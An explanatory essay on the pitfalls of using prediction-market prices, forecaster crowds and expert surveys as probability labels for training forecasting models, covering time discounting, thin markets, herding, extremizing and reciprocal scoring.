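Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). Polymarket introduced its 4% rate only for selected long-running markets, and Kalshi's rate can change. Both pay on the current value of a position, so a trader whose contracts fall from 50 cents to 25 earns interest on only half the original stake. Many traders also expect to earn more than 4% elsewhere. For a trader who could earn 7% a year in shares, a 4% platform rate puts the ten-year threshold back at 34 cents.

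### How calibration changes with the horizon

For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could buy No for about 96 cents on the question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that the 4.2% return was reasonable compensation for locking up money for most of a year. A developer who treated the price as a probability would be training a model to give the event a 4% chance.

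Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found the same pattern in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before resolution, but for more distant events favourites were priced too low and longshots too high. Maresca puts the bias they found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Le's results agree, since b, averaged over subjects and trade sizes, was 0.99 in the last hour before resolution and 1.32 more than a month before.

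Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting from errors of judgement. They modelled the price of a near-certain contract as its probability multiplied by a discount factor that falls as the time to settlement grows. Among Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more, each additional 100 days to settlement added about 1.7 points to the gap between the price and how often the contracts paid out. They estimated the discount on some events and applied it to others, which removed 56% to 93% of this trend.

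The forecasts themselves improved much less. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, the correction cut the calibration error by 20% but improved the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. The researchers also excluded markets in which the price later reversed sharply. A developer can't do that with open markets, and some of those near-certain contracts will resolve the other way.

Because long-running markets are scarce, Maresca simulated them with language models as traders. Delaying resolution from four days to two years biased prices by 0.72 points, compared with about 6 points in an extension of an earlier theoretical model. Paying interest removed about 83% of the delay's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Maresca notes that language models may trade more rationally than people, so the bias could be larger with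 human traders.

Developers have almost no data for fitting a correction at horizons of five or ten years. Le's longest category is "over a month" and Gebele and Matthes' is "over 180 days". Kalshi launched in July 2021, so by December 2026 none of its contracts could have run for more than about five and a half years, and those opened since it began paying interest could not have run for much more than two.

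Questions with distant deadlines that resolve early are also unrepresentative. Most No answers are known only at the deadline, so a correction fitted in 2030 to questions with 2040 deadlines would be based mostly on events that happened.

Extending a short-run correction to ten years doesn't help much either. If the discount stayed at 4% a year, Gebele and Matthes' method would multiply the No price by 1.48 and cap the result at 100%. Every Yes price below about 32 cents would become a probability of zero, so a 5% risk and a one-in-a-million risk would get the same corrected label.

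Some contracts tie up less of traders' money, so their prices may be better training labels. On some Polymarket questions with several possible winners, traders can exchange No contracts on different candidates for cash plus Yes contracts on the rest. With eight candidates, this option should cut the discount on a near-certain No contract to about a seventh of its usual size. Gebele and Matthes found that prices in these markets stayed closer to a dollar.

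### Thin trading and fees

People usually read a market's probability as the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If the highest offer to buy is 2 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 30, the midpoint is 16 cents, even if nobody believes the probability is 16%. Prices can also be old. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the average Polymarket contract on company earnings, with about $23,000 traded, had a price update in only 41% of the hours it was open.

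High trading volume does not guarantee accurate prices. In a magazine analysis of about 6,800 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on subjects such as conflict, economics and government policy, higher volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample (Asterisk, 2026). Le found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices from trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the right probabilities than prices from single-contract trades (b = 1.74 versus 1.19). The pattern was weaker and less certain on Polymarket.

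A correction can remove an error that thin markets share, but not the noise in an individual price. Kalshi's early Covid-19 markets attracted an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, and they did. Events at 3% sometimes happen, but Asterisk reports several such misses. Developers can reduce the noise by averaging prices over several days or by leaving out markets with a wide gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, although the second remedy would exclude many long-range questions.

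Fees have a smaller effect. Kalshi's standard fee for a contract priced at m dollars is 0.07 × m × (1 − m) dollars, which is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents and 0.63 cents at 10 cents. Le found that average fees were similar across subjects, so fees can't explain why political prices are so much less accurate than sports prices.

In Whelan's model (*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*), the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. This remains true with an equal trading fee on both sides, but not with a fee on winnings. Even with equal trading fees, returns after fees show a form of favourite-longshot bias because the fee is a larger share of the stake on longshots. Kalshi's fee on a 10-cent stake, for example, is 0.63 cents, or 6.3%. Developers should therefore compare prices with how often contracts win rather than with traders' profits. A correction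 fitted this way will include the effect of fees until the platform changes them.

### Contracts that ask a different question

A price can be perfectly calibrated for its contract but still be the wrong label for the question a developer gives the model. In 2025 Polymarket asked "Will Russia capture Kostyantynivka by August 31?" According to Gebele and Matthes, the contract actually depended on whether Russia captured the town's railway station, judged mainly by a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. The shading on the map had to last through the next full daily update, and shading that indicated only infiltration did not count. A reader could reasonably think Russia had captured most of the town while the contract was on course to resolve No.

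The earnings contracts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied have a similar problem. The contract "Will NVIDIA beat quarterly earnings?" pays if earnings per share exceed the analysts' average forecast from when the market opened. In the sample, 74% of companies beat that forecast, a high rate that researchers often attribute to analysts lowering their forecasts to please company managers. The price may accurately reflect the probability that the contract will pay but be a poor measure of whether the results will surprise investors. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model settle according to Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, so their prices forecast a popularity ranking.

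A correction fitted to resolved markets can't solve this at any horizon, because the recorded outcomes follow the same rules as the prices. For Kostyantynivka, the platform records No and the price of Yes falls towards zero, so the price and the recorded outcome agree. Developers can avoid most of the problem by giving the model the full resolution rules instead of just the title, so that the question and the label refer to the same event. If no contract's terms match the question they care about, they need a different label.

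## Which errors do forecaster crowds and expert panels share?

A developer who can't find a suitable contract can ask people for probabilities directly. The median answer of 40 superforecasters doesn't depend on interest rates or on how much money each forecaster has. Combining many answers also cancels much of the individual error, but only the part that people make independently. If everyone has made the same mistake because they read the same misleading report, adding more forecasters who read it won't remove the mistake.

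### How many forecasters is a crowd worth?

Suppose each forecaster's error has variance v, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If r is zero, this is v/n, so averaging a hundred forecasters leaves a hundredth of the variance. If r is above zero, the crowd does only as well as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose size is

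n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, a hundred forecasters count as about two independent ones (100/50.5). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this measure of effective crowd size to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

| Error correlation r | 10 forecasters count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
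| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A crowd's effective size is the number of forecasters with independent errors it is equivalent to. It cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, adding 900 people to a crowd of 100 barely increases its effective size, while lowering the correlation to 0.25 nearly doubles it.

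When forecasters share an error that changes from question to question, the labels are noisier than the size of the crowd suggests. If the same error recurs across questions, it is a bias, and the model will learn it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower AI progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Because all three groups erred in the same direction, pooling their forecasts would not have removed the error.

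Economists' forecasts show how much a real crowd can lose in this way. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) compared crowds from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters with simulated crowds whose members had no bias. The simulated crowds beat most of their members on practically every forecast, while the real crowds had only a moderate advantage over theirs. A larger analysis of the same survey, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), rejects the common assumption that individual estimates scatter evenly around the true value.

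Reia and Fontanari found that the economists' average forecast tended to have a larger error when their forecasts were more spread out. But forecasters can agree closely and still be far off. *Experts' earning forecasts* reports that the typical error in analysts' forecasts of company earnings was about 10 times the spread between analysts for companies in the S&P index, about 7 times for those in the European Union, and about 40 times for all US companies.

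A ratio of 10 means that the shared part of the error has about 100 times the variance of the individual part. The analysts' errors would then have a correlation of about 0.99, so averaging any number of forecasts would be barely more accurate than using one. *Experts' earning forecasts* attributes this to herding, on the grounds that information poor enough to allow such large errors should also have led to more disagreement. Unforeseeable events could also explain it. If a factory burns down after all the analysts have submitted their forecasts, they will all miss in the same direction without having copied anyone. The ratio is based on the forecasts' distance from the outcome, but a developer needs to know their distance from the best forecast anyone could have made at the time, which is usually smaller.

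### Why forecasters copy one another

Copying earlier answers can be sensible for each person and still make the crowd less accurate. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review the theory behind this in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. It began in 1992 with a model of their own and another by the economist Abhijit Banerjee. In the simplest version, people take turns answering a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each person has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer, say, 70% of the time, and can see earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

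Ann goes first and follows her evidence, which favours Yes. If Bob's evidence also favours Yes, he agrees. If it favours No, the two pieces cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says Yes. Carol knows that Ann's evidence favoured Yes and that Bob's probably did too, so she should say Yes even if her own evidence favours No. Dan therefore learns nothing new from her answer. He is in the same position as Carol was, and so is everyone after him, a pattern called an information cascade.

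With 70% evidence, there is a 79% chance that a cascade starts after only two people. The formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues give for the chance that the cascade is correct is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

where p is the reliability of each person's evidence. For p = 0.7 this is about 75%, barely better than asking one person. If eleven people voted in secret instead, the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

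Asking for probabilities largely prevents cascades, because a forecaster who says 64% instead of 71% reveals something about their evidence. If people answer in steps of ten percentage points and each gives the step nearest to their belief, then by the same reasoning a cascade starts only when one side is ahead by five pieces of evidence, and it is correct about 98.6% of the time. A very coarse scale can be worse than Yes or No. If the only choices are 0%, 50% and 100%, someone whose evidence points to 70% or 30% will say 50% in both cases, so others can't tell which way the evidence points.

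Incentives can also bring cascades back, even when people can choose any number. In Banerjee's model, they earn something only if their number is exactly right. An earlier answer might be exactly right, so copying it is better than choosing a number slightly to one side. A proper scoring rule doesn't create this problem because it gives credit for being close.

Forecasters may also copy each other to protect their reputations. An analyst who makes the same mistake as everyone else can blame events instead of looking incompetent. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, skilled managers tend to receive the same signal while unskilled ones receive random noise, so agreeing with a colleague makes a manager look skilled. This can sustain a consensus that many of its members privately doubt, and the published forecasts used to train a model would not include those doubts.

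Competition can push forecasters away from the consensus, because someone who wants first prize in a contest gains little from matching the average. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) reports earlier work in which about 10% of financial analysts moved away from the consensus, a behavior called anti-herding. Their individual forecasts may be less accurate and still improve the average.

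Finally, many forecasters see another forecast before they give their own. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench could see the market price on all 90 of their market questions. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." Their median still improved on the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 questions that have resolved, against 0.100 for the market price on the day their forecasts were due. But because they had seen the price, a median close to it is not a second, independent opinion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that an AI system could have a similar influence if many forecasters consult it privately.

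### Hiding the crowd's number

The best evidence on showing forecasters other people's forecasts comes from Estimize, a website where professionals, students and amateurs predict company earnings. For years, users could open a page with the current consensus and everyone's individual forecasts before entering their own. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) uses records of who viewed that page. Its main sample contains 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements.

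Looking at the page made individuals more accurate, by about 0.7 cents per share, but made the consensus less accurate. Da and Huang split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the forecaster had looked at the page. The average forecast of those who hadn't looked was closer to the truth 59% of the time.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a company earns 50 cents a share, and two forecasters working separately say 40 and 56. Their average is 48, which is 2 cents out. Now suppose the second forecaster sees the 40 and moves halfway towards it, to 48. That forecaster's error has fallen from 6 cents to 2, but the average is now 44, which is 6 cents out. In general,

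squared error of the average = average squared error − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Working separately, the pair have 68 − 64 = 4. After the second forecaster looks, they have 52 − 16 = 36. Individual errors fell, but the spread that had been cancelling them fell further.

People who chose to look may have had less information of their own, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the site. For randomly selected companies and users, Estimize hid the page, collected a blind forecast, then revealed the page and let the user revise. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised forecast for ten companies, less accurate for two and tied for one. Estimize stopped showing the consensus in November 2015, and the consensus became more accurate over the following year.

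Estimize gave large rewards for beating the Wall Street consensus. In Da and Huang's regression, users who hadn't looked at the page put about 1.7 times as much weight on their own information as would have been best for their individual accuracy. For users who had looked, the figure was about 1.2. The page therefore brought users closer to the best weighting for themselves, but that weighting put too little weight on private information for the good of the group.

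The forecasts that others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but the consensus tended to move towards them. Early mistakes by popular users were therefore likely to remain in the final average.

Seeing other people's answers can make a crowd more or less accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helped depended on how far a few people dominated the network and on how the initial estimates were distributed. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that when a crowd starts out biased, discussion can draw people more tightly around the wrong answer. A developer looking only at the final forecasts would see the strong agreement but not the initial bias.

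The Estimize results are about forecasts of quantities and may not apply to probability forecasts, such as those for an election. Still, when a developer is paying for a panel, it costs little to collect each person's forecast before they see anyone else's. On an existing platform, the developer can use the forecasts people made before they saw the crowd's forecast, although these will be older and reflect less recent news.

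Slow updating is the error most likely to pass to a model. Suppose a piece of news should move a forecast from 30% to 50%, but the crowd moves only to 40% because people stay near the old consensus. A model trained on many such labels will learn to give news half the weight it should.

### Why averages are too cautious

Even if forecasters don't copy each other, their average can be too close to 50%. Suppose ten people start from even odds, and each has a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 60%. Their average and median are both 60%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Someone who had all ten pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and answer 98%.

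If all ten people have read the same opinion poll, they have one piece of evidence between them, and 60% is the correct forecast. Most groups fall somewhere in between.

| Separate pieces of evidence among the ten people | Right answer when all ten say 60% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

The ten forecasts are identical in every row, so the forecasts alone can't show which answer is right. Knowing that the forecasters have different evidence isn't quite enough either. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin that could have any bias. Two experts each see a test flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is two thirds. If they saw different flips, it is three quarters. If their evidence had instead been two independent signs of tomorrow's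 result itself, it would have been four fifths.

Extremizing means pushing an average away from 50% to try to recover the evidence that averaging loses. The formula that Witkowski and colleagues used squares the odds, which turns 60% into 69% and is therefore exactly right for the second row of the table. Ville Satopää and colleagues describe the general case in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). When forecasters all have the same evidence, plain averaging works well. As they share less of it, the best method gradually becomes more like counting votes, where a clear majority of mild opinions justifies a confident answer.

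In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave a second reason for extremizing. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so random errors near the top of the scale mostly pull the average down. The median is much less affected, but it doesn't recover the evidence each person lacks, so it may still need some extremizing.

Extremizing has improved crowd forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes one version as state of the art, in which the forecasts are averaged on a logarithmic scale and the average is then extremized. But the right amount of extremizing varies between crowds. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää and colleagues found that a superforecaster team's average forecast often needed little or no extremizing, and that the average needed less when forecasters rated their own expertise more highly. Team members who discuss a question presumably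 share much of their evidence before they answer, so a correction fitted to forecasters who didn't confer would make the team's labels overconfident.

The usual formula also assumes a starting point of 50%. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5%, and three people with separate evidence each raise their forecast to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so all three together support a forecast of about 33%. Squaring the odds of a 10% forecast instead gives about 1%, which moves the label in the wrong direction. This is a serious risk for rare events, where most forecasts are below 50% whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability.

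A model trained on plain averages of people's forecasts will tend to be underconfident where they had different evidence and about right where they all had the same evidence. If the developer applies the same correction for underconfidence to every label, the model may be well calibrated overall but overconfident on questions that everyone answered from a single report. To fit separate corrections, the developer would need, for each one, resolved questions on which people shared evidence to a similar degree.

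### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Expert panels add an error that recruiting more experts doesn't reduce, because everyone on the panel reads the same question. The clearest example is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

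| Survey | Year with a 50% chance, all tasks | Year with a 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If machines can do every task that workers do, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have associated occupations with physical work, or have thought about adoption despite the instructions.

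A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the participants chose the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability of the event within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second, as Grace and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version. AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so differences in expertise can't easily explain the gap. The published consensus gives the two versions equal weight, although nobody knows which is more accurate.

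A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of question wording. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many participants as the one before, which gave a more precise estimate of researchers' answers to each wording, but the answers still differed between wordings. The choice of respondents matters less than the wording. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to manage all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did, a much smaller gap than the one between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

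The consensus also depends on how the answers are combined. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the task and occupation questions and concludes that the median expert sees a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. From the task question alone, a developer would have used a label of 50% for 2047. If that 30-point difference is the label's error, the earlier calculation for bias and noise implies that about three outcomes from similar questions would be a better guide, but the developer has no such outcomes for a question about 2047.

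*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still relies on the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a fourth survey, from 2024, with results still to come. The newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but its definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker. Its answers also date from 2026, so the difference from the earlier surveys reflects three years of news as well as the wording.

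If a developer trains a model on both AI Impacts questions, the model can get a perfect score by giving one date when the question contains "tasks" and a date 69 years later when it contains "occupations". It would have learned how researchers respond to those words. The developer could penalise contradictory answers, but the penalty wouldn't show whether the first date should be later or the second one earlier.

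Sometimes a training label measures something other than what the developer thinks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But an expert who is certain that progress will fall on the border between slow and moderate might predict that votes will split evenly between those two options. The institute changed its wording after the criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. A model trained on the original figures as probabilities would have learned to report expected disagreement among experts as uncertainty about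 the event.

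## How far can human forecasts be trusted on questions that resolve in decades or never?

Human forecasts are most useful to developers on questions that won't resolve for decades, but there is very little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviews old forecasting exercises for a track record. Its main finding, quoted in *how feasible is long range forecasting*, was that it is difficult to learn much from these exercises because the forecasters often used vague wording and rarely said how confident they were. For instance, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was just over 6.1 billion, but nobody can tell whether the forecast was good because it didn't include a range.

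### Forecasts checked after 25 years

The best evidence comes from two small surveys, in 1988 and 1997, which asked for probabilities over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadlines passed in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast whether particular countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. Some of the forecasters were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists.

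| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecast gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of changes that actually occurred. It is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance. In cases where a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, the specialists had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the generalists. In the other cases, the specialists gave 9% and the generalists 13%. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders.

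These results rest on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list that became declared nuclear powers, so a forecaster who worried about South Asia and North Korea and gave low probabilities to the other countries would have done well. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, which led people to answer zero 65% of the time, so the scores can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

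In the surveys, averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. At that horizon, a simple average was slightly more accurate than a method designed to recover the separate evidence behind each forecast, though the more complex method was more accurate at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge matters less over 25 years, so most of the disagreement between forecasters is noise. If so, long-range labels need less extremizing than short-range ones.

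Many forecasters also seemed to underestimate how risk builds up. If an event has a steady probability f of happening in any five-year period, its probability over 25 years is

1 − (1 − f)⁵.

A five-year forecast of 10% therefore implies about 41% over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecasts were 10% or higher gave lower long-range forecasts than the formula implies. A model trained on their answers would learn to raise its forecasts too little as the time horizon lengthens. But raising the labels to fit the formula might not have made them more accurate, because the 25-year forecasts on nuclear weapons were already about six percentage points too high on average, although those on borders were about three points too low.

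### Surprises about AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

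| AI result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less than it did in 2024, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The superforecasters were closer than the experts on both questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

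Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. On questions like these, a developer could have produced labels at least as good by extending the current trend.

AI has continued to surprise forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI has since solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize, and Alexander cites the forecast as an example of forecasters underestimating AI progress. In Todd's comparison, AI experts underestimated recent progress less than superforecasters did, and the leaders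 of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. One event happening after being given a 5% chance proves little, and people remember surprises better than the many unlikely events that didn't happen. The four surprises in the table are also related, so together they may be little stronger evidence of a problem than one would be. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. But if all four depended on whether AI improved quickly, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one.

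This defence weakens if forecasters are repeatedly surprised. According to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If a well-calibrated group gave a 10% chance each year to progress as fast as what followed, it would be surprised three years running only once in a thousand times. Forecasters who see fast progress and still expect a slowdown the next year have a bias, and a model trained on their forecasts will learn it.

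The evidence gives more reason to distrust superforecasters' labels on AI than their labels on nuclear proliferation or borders. But drug discovery, employment and economic growth in 2040 also depend on how fast AI improves, so misjudging AI progress could cause related errors in forecasts of all of them.

### Predicting the other team

Forecasters have less reason to work hard on a question if nobody can score their answers for decades. Several methods address this by scoring forecasts against other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which an organiser recruits people with strong track records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

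If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, doing the same is a good way to match its forecast. But people can also match with little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who are asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work and they all expect careful people to reach the same answer.

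That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose everyone starts with a published estimate of 100,000 deaths, then finds one private piece of evidence that deserves as much weight as the estimate. Anna's evidence points to 300,000, so her honest forecast is 200,000. She expects other people's evidence to point to 200,000 on average, so she expects their honest forecasts to average 150,000. To match them, she should say 150,000. If they reason the same way, she should go lower still, and the only stable answer is the original 100,000. If everyone cared equally about accuracy and the prize, Anna would forecast about 167,000.

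The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. In practice, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anna can then expect the other team to know what she knows. However, forecasters who share more evidence are also more likely to make the same errors.

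### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on ten questions about subjects such as Covid-19, the weather and oil prices, all of which resolved within four weeks. They recruited participants online and had 1,284 after exclusions. They randomly assigned 423 to compete for prizes based on the outcomes and 428 to compete for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The other 433 could win a prize only by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

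The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the average error in the lottery group. Lower is better.

| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes based on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as outcome scoring for central forecasts and slightly worse when each person's estimates of unusually high and low results were included. Both methods did better than the lottery. This shows that people will make an effort to predict a respected panel's answers, but not that the panel would be right about events 25 years away, because these superforecasters were answering short-range questions of the kind they were already good at.

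The second test used questions that no outcome could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. They worked for two weeks and did not see anyone else's forecasts for the first four days. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save more than 40,000 lives that year.

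Their forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the count had almost reached 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 count was near the forecasters' own 75th percentile, so that miss alone is not evidence of poor calibration. But reciprocal scoring can penalize an accurate forecast. Against a median of 280,000, a forecast of 379,000 would score no better than one of 181,000, since both are 99,000 away.

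If both teams share a bias, each scores best by including it in its forecast. Karger and colleagues rely on choosing forecasters known to be accurate, which makes a shared bias less likely but can't rule it out. In an anonymous survey after the tournament, seven of 19 participants said they hadn't always reported their exact beliefs.

Later research supports some of the policy rankings, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. It is less favourable to stay-at-home orders, although the order in the tournament was stricter than most real American ones. Agreement with research is also weaker evidence than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that forecasters could match the findings by repeating the best-known paper's results. Two teams could agree with each other for the same reason.

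Reciprocal scoring may be more useful alongside questions that will resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one. Forecasters would get feedback within days, and researchers could eventually learn whether people who predicted the other team's forecasts well also predicted the event well.

### Correcting for other people's errors

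*Surrogate Scoring Rules* describes a way to remove bias from the reference answer before using it to score anyone. Suppose a question has no outcome yet, but another forecaster's report provides a provisional Yes or No. This answer is wrong some of the time. Let e₁ be the chance that it says No when the event happens, and e₀ the chance that it says Yes when the event doesn't. If S₁ and S₀ are the ordinary scores that a forecast would get for Yes and No outcomes, the corrected scores are

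provisional Yes: ((1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

provisional No: ((1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁) / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

For example, a 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. With e₁ at 30% and e₀ at 10%, the corrected score is −0.11 for a provisional Yes and about 0.557 for a provisional No. If the event happens, the provisional answer is Yes 70% of the time, so the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.11) + 0.3 × 0.557 = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the provisional answer is Yes 10% of the time, and the expected score is 0.49. In both cases, the corrected score equals, on average, the Brier score based on the true outcome.

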